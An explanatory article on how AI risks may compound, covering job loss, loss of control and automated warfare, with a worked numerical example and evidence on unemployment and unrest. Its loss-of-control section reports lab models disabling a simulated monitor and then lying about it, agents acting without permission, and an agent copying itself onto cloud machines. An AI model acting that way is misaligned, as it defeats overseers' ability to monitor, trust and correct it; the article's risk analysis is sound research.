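# How AI risks can compound: technological unemployment, loss of control and automated warfare

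## Three AI risks and the links between them

Researchers often discuss three ways that artificial intelligence (AI) could harm whole societies, which are mass job loss, loss of human control over AI systems, and warfare by automated forces. Most research studies these risks one at a time, but a smaller literature examines whether they compound, meaning that two or more together would do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) made an early case that harms from AI systems already in use may worsen other dangers, including ones from which humanity could not recover. Like much of the later writing, it is a position paper that proposes mechanisms without estimating how likely they are.

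### Technological unemployment

Technological unemployment is temporary or lasting job loss caused by machines taking over work. For example, a supermarket may install self-service tills and lay off its cashiers. Economists have long disagreed about whether such losses lead to lasting unemployment or are temporary because new work appears.

AI has revived the argument. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on more than 100 experts, trace the present disagreement partly to assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people can and whether new kinds of work will appear for people. Economists who think people will keep an advantage in many tasks expect only a modest effect on total employment, while those who think AI will surpass people at almost everything expect wages and employment to fall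 substantially.

As of late 2026, the measurable effects of AI on employment are small, and economists dispute even those. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that US unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations with more tasks that AI can do, especially among young workers. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026. In Kaymak's study, workers in the affected occupations took longer to find new jobs but did not leave their old ones any faster, so some of the job loss may consist of vacancies that employers never opened. This matters for the argument that unemployment breeds unrest, because a slow search for work may not anger people the way a mass layoff does.

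### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways their operators cannot reliably predict, limit or stop. Bengio and colleagues define it much more narrowly, to cover only cases where the systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording because it keeps emergency planning focused on catastrophes. It adds that even a permanent loss need not end in extinction, because people might survive with no say in what happens to them.

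In several incidents in 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) acted without permission, though their developers have so far contained them. These incidents meet the broad definition of loss of control but not the strict one.

Bengio and colleagues argue that for control to fail in the strict sense, an AI system would need certain capabilities, a tendency to use them against its operators' wishes, and a setting that gave it the chance. The capabilities include evading oversight, working unaided for long periods and continuing to run when people try to shut it down. Researchers have seen crude versions in the laboratory, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about having done so. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not operate alone for long enough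 to pose an immediate threat of this sort, but they noted that the relevant abilities were improving quickly. That judgement predates the agent incidents of the summer.

A person could create this tendency by telling the system to undermine control, but the more common worry is misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. A small experiment described in the same review shows how this can happen without malice. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody had noticed during training that it had learned to reach the spot rather than collect the coin.

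Bengio and colleagues describe the setting in terms of what the AI system is connected to, the channels through which it can act, and the actions it is authorized to take. By this measure, a customer-service chatbot can do little harm, but an agent with a cloud-computing account could start up new machines and copy itself onto them. This suggests a link to technological unemployment and automated warfare. An employer who replaces a clerk with an agent has to give the agent the clerk's passwords and authority, and an army that automates a weapon gives software authority over some of its most dangerous equipment.

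Humans could lose control of AI suddenly or gradually. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats these as separate risks. In the sudden case, a single, extremely capable system takes decisive action before anyone can respond. Chin compares this to the Chilean coup of September 1973, in which the armed forces overthrew an elected government. The coup was planned covertly, was hard to prevent and took 17 years to undo. The comparison illustrates speed and irreversibility, but it is not evidence that an AI system could do the same.

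In the gradual case, many organisations hand decisions to many AI systems, usually for good reasons, until people can no longer take the decisions back. Suppose a bank lets software approve its loans, then dismisses the staff who knew how to assess a borrower. After ten years, nobody at the bank could overrule the software with any confidence. When this happens across the economy and the state, and people lose their influence over both, it is usually called gradual disempowerment. Chin compares this to the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs drove US share prices down and nearly $1 trillion of market value disappeared, most of it returning within half an hour. The collapse took minutes, but it followed years in which traders had handed the market over to algorithms.

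In Chin's pathway for the gradual case, capable AI displaces human labour, and people lose their autonomy because they can no longer earn a living. Job loss is a stage of losing control on this account, so finding the two together would not show whether one causes the other. A fair test has to measure employment separately from whether people can still inspect, overrule and switch off the systems they rely on.

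### Automated warfare

Automated warfare is the use of AI to select targets, direct forces or run weapons with little or no human input at each step. A clear example is a drone that searches an area, picks out a vehicle and attacks it without an operator's approval. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites an attack on retreating troops in Libya in March 2020 as the likely first use of fully autonomous drones on a battlefield.

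Automated warfare includes weapons that fire without human input, systems that retaliate automatically, and software that ranks targets for a commander who approves the list without real scrutiny. Hendrycks and colleagues cite MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency program revealed by a leak in 2014. It was designed to detect and block cyberattacks without human help, and the leak raised the possibility that it might one day strike back on its own. As of late 2026, armed forces use AI widely, and human involvement in decisions varies greatly from one system to the next.

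Automated warfare and loss of control overlap, but either can occur without the other. An automated force may cause terrible harm while doing exactly what its commanders want, in which case nobody has lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a fictional army that promises to keep "a human in the loop" but fears a surprise attack. It loses control, in the same sense as the bank, by giving up human approval a little at a time because its enemies might react faster.

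### Accidents, misuse and the effect of many actors

AI risks can be divided into accidents, misuse and structural risks. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. In misuse, a person uses AI for a harmful purpose, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that these two categories cover only the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which many later writers call systemic. It arises when technology changes the incentives of many actors at once, and this leads to harm even though the machines work properly and nobody intends it.

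Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railways before the First World War as a historical example. In one well-known account, which historians still debate, the railways worked properly, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to this account, that pushed states that were mostly acting defensively into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for such cases is whether the danger would have dropped much if one person had behaved differently. If it would have barely changed, the situation is the source of the danger.

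An apparent accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that jerky braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

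The three harms fall into different categories. Technological unemployment is almost wholly systemic, because each firm cuts staff for its own reasons and none sets out to cause mass joblessness. Most accounts treat a sudden loss of control as an accident, or as misuse if someone releases the system deliberately, whereas a gradual loss of control is systemic. Automated warfare is harder to place. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists autonomous weapons under misuse, while Hendrycks and colleagues put automated warfare under competitive pressure, next to mass unemployment. Both placements are reasonable, because an aggressor uses such weapons on purpose and a frightened neighbour builds them because the aggressor has. A false alarm in either country's system would be an accident.

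Some people have criticised these categories. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader took the post to argue that much of the danger comes from negligence, which is neither intended nor an innocent accident. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked there that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That is a real drawback of the word, since the engineers at Uber were under pressure but also made a choice. Grey and Segerie accept that most real risks mix several causes and keep the categories as an aid to explanation. The categories seem to be useful for little more than that.

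### The possible links

Incentives help explain how one harm might lead to another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a company in a race that saves money on security, so one of its AI systems leaks and someone with bad intentions obtains it. They also suggest that AI weapons would make a loss of control deadlier, though not necessarily more likely. Both examples are hypothetical, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't measure how often such a sequence would occur. The table lists the links that come up most in arguments about the three harms.

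| Cause | Effect | Supposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Social unrest | People who lose their income and prospects turn against their governments |
| Job loss | Weaker oversight of AI | Employers dismiss the people who could check the machines' work or take it over |
| Rivalry between states or companies | Weaker safety | Careful developers fall behind, so everyone spends less time on testing and safeguards |
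| Automated forces | Escalation | Systems respond to an error, and to each other, before people can step in |
| Escaped AI agents | Conflict between states | An agent attacks a country's computer systems, and that country blames a rival and retaliates |
| All three harms together | Overloaded governments | Officials lack the money, time and expertise for several emergencies at once, so each does more harm |

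Some of these links have more precedent in earlier work than others. Chin uses political instability after mass unemployment as the standard example of a second-order effect, a harm that arises in response to an earlier one. The link from escaped agents to conflict is more of an extension of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that the victim of an untraceable AI-driven cyberattack might retaliate against the wrong party, and the same mistake seems possible when the attacker is an escaped agent that no government sent.

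Rivalry is a possible common cause of the three harms. Grey and Segerie class races as a "risk amplifier", something that makes every category of risk more likely and more severe. If competition pushes firms to replace workers, laboratories to rush their testing and armies to automate, all three harms could grow together without any of them causing another. This would look much the same as compounding, because all three harms would be getting worse in both cases.

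Chin describes a case in which several risks occur together. A race to develop AI leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. Chin calls this a polycrisis, meaning several crises that interact to do more harm together than they would separately. But Chin assigns no probability to any pathway, and a four-step scenario can be coherent and still very unlikely.

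The evidence has to show which links are real, how much each cause raises the likelihood or severity of its effect, and whether the links form a chain, which is easy to take for granted. Unemployment might well cause unrest, and automated forces might well turn a false alarm into a war, without the unrest contributing to the war. For the two to be linked, the unrest would have to make a government more willing to fight or less able to supervise its automated forces.

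## What it means for risks to compound, and how to measure it

Some writers on AI risk list ways one harm might contribute to another, while others make the more exact claim that the harms compound. Only the more exact claim gives researchers something to measure.

### Three statements of the idea

Hendrycks and colleagues end their survey of catastrophic AI risks with a short discussion of how the risks connect. Besides the company whose AI system leaks, they imagine a research team that is racing rivals and mistakes general improvements in its AI for improvements in safety. The mistake brings more capable systems sooner and leaves less time to learn how to control them. It also puts more pressure on the rivals, who then spend less effort on control, and eventually someone releases a powerful system that nobody can control. This is a feedback loop, in which an effect strengthens its own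 cause, whereas the leak example is a one-way chain.

In the same discussion, Hendrycks and colleagues mention that AI-enabled cyberattacks could make war more likely and that rapid automation of the economy could erode human control. They do not connect job loss to war. They offer all these links as examples and conclude that society needs broad measures against many risks at once, as well as technical research on control. They don't define what it would mean for the combination to be worse than its parts.

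In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is one abrupt event, typically caused by an AI system far more capable than people. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a further event causes collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each greenhouse gas emission seems minor. She traces the disruptions through economic, political and military systems, and illustrates them with a story set in 2040.

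The accumulative hypothesis includes a threshold, which makes it hard to test. The effect of one more disruption depends on how many came before it. A researcher who looked for interactions while society could still absorb disruptions easily might find almost none, and this would be little evidence about what happens later. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that such a model is too complex to predict anything, and replies that the complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to compounding effects and early warning signs. But designing a warning system requires some idea of where the threshold lies, and she leaves that question to later work. She also acknowledges that researchers still have to check models of these feedbacks against historical data and controlled experiments.

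Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh's scenario because all its feedbacks make matters worse. In the scenario, society moves towards disaster with little opposition, whereas in practice people organise, resist and change course. The objection is slightly too strong, since Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route allows for temporary recoveries. However, Kasirzadeh does not explain what would produce them, and a model without such forces will tend to show compounding in whatever case it is applied to.

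Later writers have used her term in different ways. Grey and Segerie adopt the distinction and list mass unemployment among the accumulative risks. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the term to harm that builds up over a person's repeated conversations with an AI system, which need not involve more than one type of harm. Harms can therefore accumulate without compounding, for example when ten equal harms together do exactly ten times the damage of one.

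The philosopher Adam Bales gives the most exact statement of the idea in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), breaking it into three claims labelled HARMS, INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE. HARMS is the claim that AI will do damage in several ways that it is natural and useful to consider separately. Without the words "natural and useful", someone could divide disinformation into what was spread on Monday and what was spread on Tuesday, and so produce as many interacting harms as they liked.

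INTERACTION is the claim that these harms will do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales believes this mainly because some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the others, through four channels that include unrest and overstretched institutions. CATASTROPHE is the claim that the total damage will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales deliberately words this claim weakly enough that one enormous harm could make it true, even if the interactions did not determine whether a catastrophe occurred. Evidence that AI might cause a catastrophe is therefore not evidence that its harms compound.

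Bales assumes that the near future will broadly resemble the present. Power remains spread among many people and institutions. Change is fast, but people can keep up, at least with the help of AI tools. AI agents become common, but none is like the hypothetical machine that conquers the world to make more paperclips, pursuing its goals without limit. Bales also assumes that AI becomes much more capable and spreads through the economy, the armed forces and research. He does not argue for these assumptions, so the model only describes what might follow if they hold. Because they apply only to the starting point, the interacting harms could still end in an extreme concentration of power, in AI systems making most of society's decisions, or in an AI takeover.

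The harms that Bales's model starts with include unemployment and new weapons, but loss of control appears mainly at the end, as a route to catastrophe. He is therefore not quite claiming that unemployment, automated warfare and loss of control all worsen one another.

Bales argues that a polycrisis deserves further study, but does not claim that it is more likely than not. He compares his approach to the way NASA engineers study how a space mission might fail. They look into failures that are plausible enough to worry about, without having to prove that any of them will happen. Bales sets aside interactions that reduce harm, such as an accident that leads to better regulation. This is reasonable when exploring a worst case, but it means that we cannot use the model to judge whether AI's harms make one another worse on balance.

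### Likelihood, severity, common causes and shared defences

People use "compounding" to describe several situations. One harm can make another more likely, as when a cyberattack starts a war. A harm can also make another more severe without changing its likelihood, as when AI weapons make a loss of control deadlier.

It is debatable whether a change in likelihood counts as compounding. Suppose unemployment makes a war more likely, and the war happens. The total damage may be only the damage from unemployment plus the damage from the war. Bales deals with this by looking at expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. By this measure, anything that makes a war more likely raises the expected harm before anyone knows whether the war will happen.

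In Kasirzadeh's example of expected value, a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice and the average legal claim is $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. She points out that "risk" can also mean an unwanted event, the cause of that event, or its probability. This ambiguity can spoil an argument about compounding. Someone who says "unemployment is a risk for war" may mean only that unemployment could be one cause of war, without specifying how much it raises the probability of war or the expected damage.

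A common cause can make harms occur together when neither affects the other. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, illustrate this with essential services such as electricity, water and communications. A weakness in shared software may bring down several services at once, or a failure in one may cause the next to fail. Both can happen in the same emergency, and they warn that a correlation between failures does not show that one led to another. The remedies also differ, since backup power for the water pumps helps if the electricity fails first but does nothing about a fault in the pumps' own software.

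Harms can also compound by damaging or overloading a shared defence. Suppose a country has one emergency team, and any crisis costs $1 billion if the team attends to it and $5 billion if nobody does. Two crises in different years cost $2 billion. If they happen in the same week, the team can attend to only one, and the total is $6 billion. Neither crisis caused the other, and they need not share a cause. The extra $4 billion comes entirely from the lack of a second team. A researcher looking for this sort of compounding would have to study how much spare capacity governments have, and could learn little from asking whether one crisis tends to follow another.

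### An invented example with numbers

A small calculation shows how much these differences matter. All the numbers in it are invented, and they are not estimates of any real risk. Let U stand for mass unemployment, W for automated war and L for loss of control, all within the same period. Suppose that:

- the probability of U is 0.3;
- the probability of W is 0.10 without U and 0.15 with it;
- the probability of L is 0.04 without W and 0.10 with it.

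Unemployment affects loss of control only by making war more likely. The overall probability of war is

P(W) = 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.115,

and the overall probability of losing control is

P(L) = 0.04 + 0.115 × 0.06 = 0.0469.

If unemployment had no effect on war, P(L) would be 0.046. The link from unemployment to war adds only 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.0009, or about 2% of the total. The effect is small because mass unemployment may not happen, and if it does, it raises the chance of war by only five percentage points. War in turn raises the chance of losing control by only six points. Even if mass unemployment were certain, P(L) would rise only to 0.049.

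Effects shrink in this way along any chain of weak links, and they also become harder to estimate. If each of the three numbers in the product could be half or twice as large, the result could be anything from 0.0001 to 0.0072.

Severity can change the picture. Count a loss of control in peacetime as one unit of harm, and suppose that it does ten units of harm during an automated war, not counting the damage from the war itself. The probability of L together with W is 0.115 × 0.10 = 0.0115, and the probability of L without W is 0.885 × 0.04 = 0.0354. The expected harm from losing control is then

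0.0354 × 1 + 0.0115 × 10 = 0.1504.

This is more than three times the 0.0469 that results if the harm is always one unit. The table separates the effect of war on likelihood from its effect on severity.

| What war does to loss of control | Probability of L | Expected harm from L |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| Makes it more likely | 0.0469 | 0.0469 |
| Makes it ten times as harmful, but no more likely | 0.0400 | 0.0814 |
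| Makes it both more likely and ten times as harmful | 0.0469 | 0.1504 |

With these numbers, the effect on severity matters far more than the effect on likelihood, and together they add more than the sum of their separate contributions. This also makes unemployment more important. Without its link to war, the expected harm in the last row would be 0.136, so the link now adds 0.0144, or almost 10% of the total. A weak chain can still matter if it leads to a situation in which everything else does more damage. The tenfold figure affects the result more than any other number in the example and is also the hardest to justify.

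The calculation also leaves out feedback loops. Suppose that each cut in one laboratory's safety work leads its rivals to make further cuts, and that each round is a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is one-tenth, the total is only about 1.1 times the first cut. If it is nine-tenths, the total is ten times the first cut, and if it is one or more, the cuts keep growing until something else stops them. Bales similarly notes that loops are most worrying if their effect fades slowly or not at all from one round to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues do not estimate this fraction for the race they describe, and it could be at either end of the range.

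### How a common cause can imitate compounding

The figures for unemployment and war could arise without a causal link between the two. Suppose an intense rivalry between states is under way half the time. While it lasts, mass unemployment has a probability of 0.45 and automated war 0.185. At other times, the probabilities are 0.15 and 0.045. Unemployment has no effect on war in either period.

The overall probabilities of unemployment and war are still 0.3 and 0.115, and war still occurs in 15% of cases with mass unemployment and 10% of cases without it. A researcher who recorded only unemployment and war could not tell this world from the first one, however many cases they collected.

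But a policy that prevented unemployment would reduce the probability of war from 11.5% to 10% if unemployment helps to cause war, and would leave it at 11.5% if rivalry causes both unemployment and war. To tell which is the case, researchers need either a measure of the rivalry or cases in which unemployment rose for a reason unrelated to the rivalry.

### Double counting and multiplied scores

Adding up overlapping harms can easily lead to double counting. In the example, the ten units of harm exclude the war's own damage. If they included people killed in the war, and someone then added a separate figure for the war, the total would count those deaths twice. Chin's account of gradual loss of control creates a similar problem, because job loss is one of its stages. Adding the damage from unemployment to that from the whole process would count lost wages twice. Bales notes this danger but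 does not work out how to divide the damage among the harms.

There is also a mathematical point that seems to contradict the idea of compounding. As Sienicki and Sienicki explain, expected losses always add up, provided that nobody counts the same loss twice:

E[L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ] = E[L₁] + E[L₂] + … + E[Lₙ].

Each numbered L is the loss from one harm, and E means the expected value. The equation holds even if the harms affect one another, as long as each loss includes those effects. In the invented example, loss of control contributes 0.04 in isolation and 0.1504 once war can affect it. Using 0.04 in the total would leave out the compounding, while adding a separate amount for "interaction" to a total that uses 0.1504 would count it twice.

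Multiplying the factors along a causal chain produces a larger error. In the example, unemployment makes war 1.5 times as likely, and war makes loss of control 2.5 times as likely. Unemployment raises the probability of loss of control from 0.046 to 0.049, which is about 1.07 times, whereas multiplying the two factors would give 3.75. The factor of 2.5 applies only when there is a war, and in this example war is unlikely with or without unemployment.

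Multiplying overall probabilities can also make a danger look too small. For these three harms, it gives about 0.0016 as the chance that all of them occur. The correct figure is 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.0045, almost three times as high, because each harm is more likely once the previous one has happened.

Multiplying scores is worse still, because the product has no clear meaning. If an official rates each harm from zero to five, a four need not mean twice as much danger as a two. Multiplication also treats every factor as essential. If the official gave unemployment a zero, the combined score would be zero, yet in the example there is a 4% chance of losing control with neither unemployment nor war. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly object to always multiplying factors such as an AI system's capability, autonomy and access. A person with bad intentions may do great harm with a system that has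 very little autonomy, so a low score for autonomy should not cancel out the other scores.

### What researchers have been able to measure

The example needs an interaction coefficient, a number that measures how much one harm changes the probability or severity of another. As of October 2026, no coefficient based on data has been found for unemployment, automated warfare and loss of control, though one may exist. The available methods can help organise a judgement about the coefficient, but they don't provide its value.

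One method, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks a possible disaster into steps and estimates the likelihood of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) asks assessors to consider whether one step changes the likelihood of later ones, and provides a grid for recording how different aspects of an AI system might combine to create new dangers. This should make assessors less likely to overlook an interaction, but they still have to rely on judgement to estimate its size.

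*Dark Speculation* (2025) considers applying one of insurers' long-standing models of total losses to AI. In this model, harmful events occur at random and each causes a loss of random size. The calculation becomes manageable if the size of the losses is independent of how often they occur, but compounding may break that assumption. In the invented example, war makes loss of control both more likely and more harmful. Multiplying the overall probability of losing control by a severity averaged over war and peace would give an expected harm of about 0.095 instead of 0.1504, an underestimate of more than a third.

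Some researchers have put numbers on AI risks within a single field. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step method that relies on expert judgement for its quantities, and applies the method to AI-enabled cyberattacks. In seven of the nine models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the estimated risk from cyberattacks was higher when attackers used the AI systems of the time than when they did not. The paper advises against using the exact numbers to make decisions. Given this caution about one type of misuse, a precise multiplier for the effect of unemployment on war deserves very little trust.

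*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats modelling how risks depend on each other as an unsolved problem. It notes that past data are sparse or absent for the rarest and most severe harms. Experts can give estimates instead, but little research has examined how well this works for advanced AI.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 1,300 experts, according to PreventionWeb's summary, *Global risks report 2026* (2026). Respondents chose inequality as the most interconnected global risk for the second year running, followed by an economic downturn. This gives some reason to look closely at job loss, which could worsen both. But the survey measures which risks experts believe are connected, and a respondent who sees inequality and conflict rise together may be seeing two effects of a common cause. The link from job loss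 to unrest is easier to study directly than most other links, because mass layoffs have happened many times before.

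## Whether job loss leads to unrest and war

For AI to cause a war through unemployment, it has to put many people out of work or keep them from finding jobs, those people have to become angry enough to act, and their anger has to push a government into fighting. Researchers have studied each of these steps, mostly in cases that didn't involve AI.

### What AI had done to jobs by the end of 2026

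US unemployment fell from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. A fall of 178,000 people in the labour force held the rate down, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November*. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers had still added an average of 86,000 jobs a month in 2026 up to October, compared with fewer than 10,000 a month in 2025. AI contributed to this increase, because a boom in building data centres helped construction firms and factories start hiring again.

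The clearest sign of damage is among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined US payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

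Experienced workers showed no such gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing the ones they had. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found a similar pattern in separate administrative records. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI.

Fairlie and Wu used a government household survey instead and found no jump in graduate unemployment. Unemployment among recent graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3% in the summer of 2026, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026), within the range of 6.3% to 7.8% for the summers since 2022. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase in 2026.

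Both results could be right. If a graduate who hoped to become a programmer takes a job in a shop, employment in programming falls but unemployment does not rise. This pattern would not cause mass joblessness, but it could still leave many people with worse careers than they expected.

Economists also disagree about how much of the gap is due to AI. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The Harvard economist David Deming dates the fall in junior hiring to six months before ChatGPT appeared, and suspects that firms see less value in hiring a beginner who will work from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they account for interest rates and remote work, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked. But they do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it predates ChatGPT,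 and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data.

Evidence from other countries is no clearer. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites German research that found no statistically significant link between AI and youth employment after allowing for remote work and the recession. It also cites a study of 110 economies in which job advertisements fell in exposed occupations, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. In the paper's own survey, managers at 1,435 German firms expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners but also of experienced staff. If managers act on these expectations, the effect could spread beyond the young.

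AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but it has not caused mass unemployment. Evidence about the political effects of mass unemployment therefore has to come from older cases.

### Why people without work might fight

According to the opportunity-cost argument, people who join a rebellion give up whatever they could have earned in peace, so someone without a job gives up much less than someone with a good one. Unemployment should therefore make rebels easier to recruit, even if the unemployed are no angrier than anybody else.

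A simple model shows how this fits with the rival explanations. Suppose that a person joins a rebellion if

pV + g > w + c.

Here p is the chance that the rebellion succeeds, and V is the person's share of the prize if it does. The letter g stands for the satisfaction of acting on a grievance, w for the income from peaceful work, and c for the expected harm from injury or punishment. If p is 0.05, V is 300, g is zero, w is 10 and c is 8, the expected gain from fighting is 15 and the expected loss is 18, so the person stays at work. If w falls to 5, the expected loss drops to 13 and the person joins the rebellion.

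The prize matters as much as the wage. A slump that halved the wage might also halve the wealth worth seizing. Fighting would then be worth only 7.5, and the person would stay at home despite the lower wage. This is one reason recessions need not lead to rebellions. AI, however, might reduce wages while making the economy richer. If the prize rose to 400 as the wage fell to 5, fighting would be worth 20 and cost 13. But rebels might not be able to seize the gains from AI. An oil well keeps producing for whoever holds it, while a data centre depends on imported chips, specialist staff and customers who can go elsewhere.

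Grievance theories emphasise g. In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the political scientist Ted Gurr argued that people turn to violence because of relative deprivation, the gap between what they think they deserve and what they can get. On this view, a graduate working in a shop may be more dangerous to a government than a labourer who has always been poor. Collier and Hoeffler challenged such theories in *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (2004), finding that measures of economic opportunity predicted civil wars better than most measures of inequality and political rights. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch replied in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011) that inequality between individuals was the wrong thing to measure. They found that ethnic groups much richer or poorer than the national average were more likely to fight. Job losses from AI would not follow these ethnic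 lines, because the workers most exposed share an occupation rather than a language, a homeland or a history of persecution.

In *End Times* (2023), the historian Peter Turchin argues that societies become unstable when they produce many more candidates for powerful and prestigious positions than there are positions to fill. Some of the disappointed candidates then use their education, money and connections to organise ordinary people who have grievances. If AI reduces the number of openings in law, finance and software while universities keep producing graduates, Turchin's theory would predict instability even if unemployment is low.

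In his formal work, Turchin measures political stress by multiplying popular hardship, competition within the elite and the financial weakness of the state, so the result can be low even when two of the three are high. He correctly forecast in 2010 that the United States would become less stable in the following decade. His supporters often cite this, but one correct forecast of something as broad as instability is weak evidence for a theory. Part of the theory has better support. *The People Want the Fall of the Regime* (Campante and Chor, 2014) used international survey data and found that people who earned less than their education would predict were more likely to protest.

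### From job loss to votes and riots

The historical case closest to AI is probably the Captain Swing riots, which began in England in 1830. Farm labourers had relied on threshing grain by hand for winter work, until threshing machines replaced them. The labourers smashed machines, burned barns and sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary Captain Swing. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage Against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements to work out which parishes had the machines, and found that riots were roughly twice as common there.

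This comparison alone does not show that the machines caused the riots, because farmers might have bought them in places where they already got on badly with their workers. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. The machines worked best on wheat, which grows well in heavy soil, and heavy soil is unlikely to lead to riots in any other way. Parishes with heavy soil did have more riots. The effect was smaller where labourers could find other work, and larger where landowners had enclosed the common land that poor families used.

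The riots did not turn into a civil war. The rioters mostly attacked property, and the government suppressed the riots, hanging 19 people and transporting hundreds to Australia. The unrest may have led to reform. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) found that places near the riots gave more support to reforming candidates in the election of 1831. A year later, Parliament extended the right to vote.

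In modern democracies, people hurt by automation have mostly expressed their anger by voting. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Because robots might already have pushed some voters out of better jobs, the researchers estimated which jobs people with the same characteristics would have held before robots became common. They measured each voter's exposure by combining how easily machines could do those jobs with how quickly the voter's country was adopting robots. Voters with greater exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for attitudes to immigration and other cultural explanations.

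Economic pain does not always increase support for the far right. In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016) examined elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870 and found that the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30% after a financial crisis, for example from 10% to about 13%. They found no comparable rise after ordinary recessions. One possible reason is that voters blame bankers and politicians for a financial crisis but may see a recession as bad luck.

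It therefore matters whom people blame when AI takes their jobs. In *Misattributed Blame?* (2022), the political scientist Nicole Wu found that American workers at greater risk from automation were more likely to oppose free trade and favour restrictions on immigration. If workers blame foreigners for a threat that comes from machines, this could affect relations between states, although opposing a trade agreement is very different from wanting a war.

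People may find AI easier to blame than industrial robots. In a 2026 ZipRecruiter survey, 47% of recent US graduates said that AI had already affected hiring in their field, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). An August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. But worry does not necessarily change what people want from politics. In Baobao Zhang's experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), telling Americans about the threat of automation barely changed their policy preferences. Reading about other people's job losses may have less effect than losing a job.

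Recent protests in Nepal show how hard it is to isolate the role of unemployment. In September 2025, mass demonstrations by young people brought down the prime minister within two days. About a fifth of young Nepalis in the labour force were out of work, and many had to go abroad to earn a living. But the immediate trigger was a ban on social media, and protesters were also furious about corruption. AI had little to do with the protests. Youth unemployment had been high for years without producing a revolt, which suggests that it made unrest more likely but does not explain the timing.

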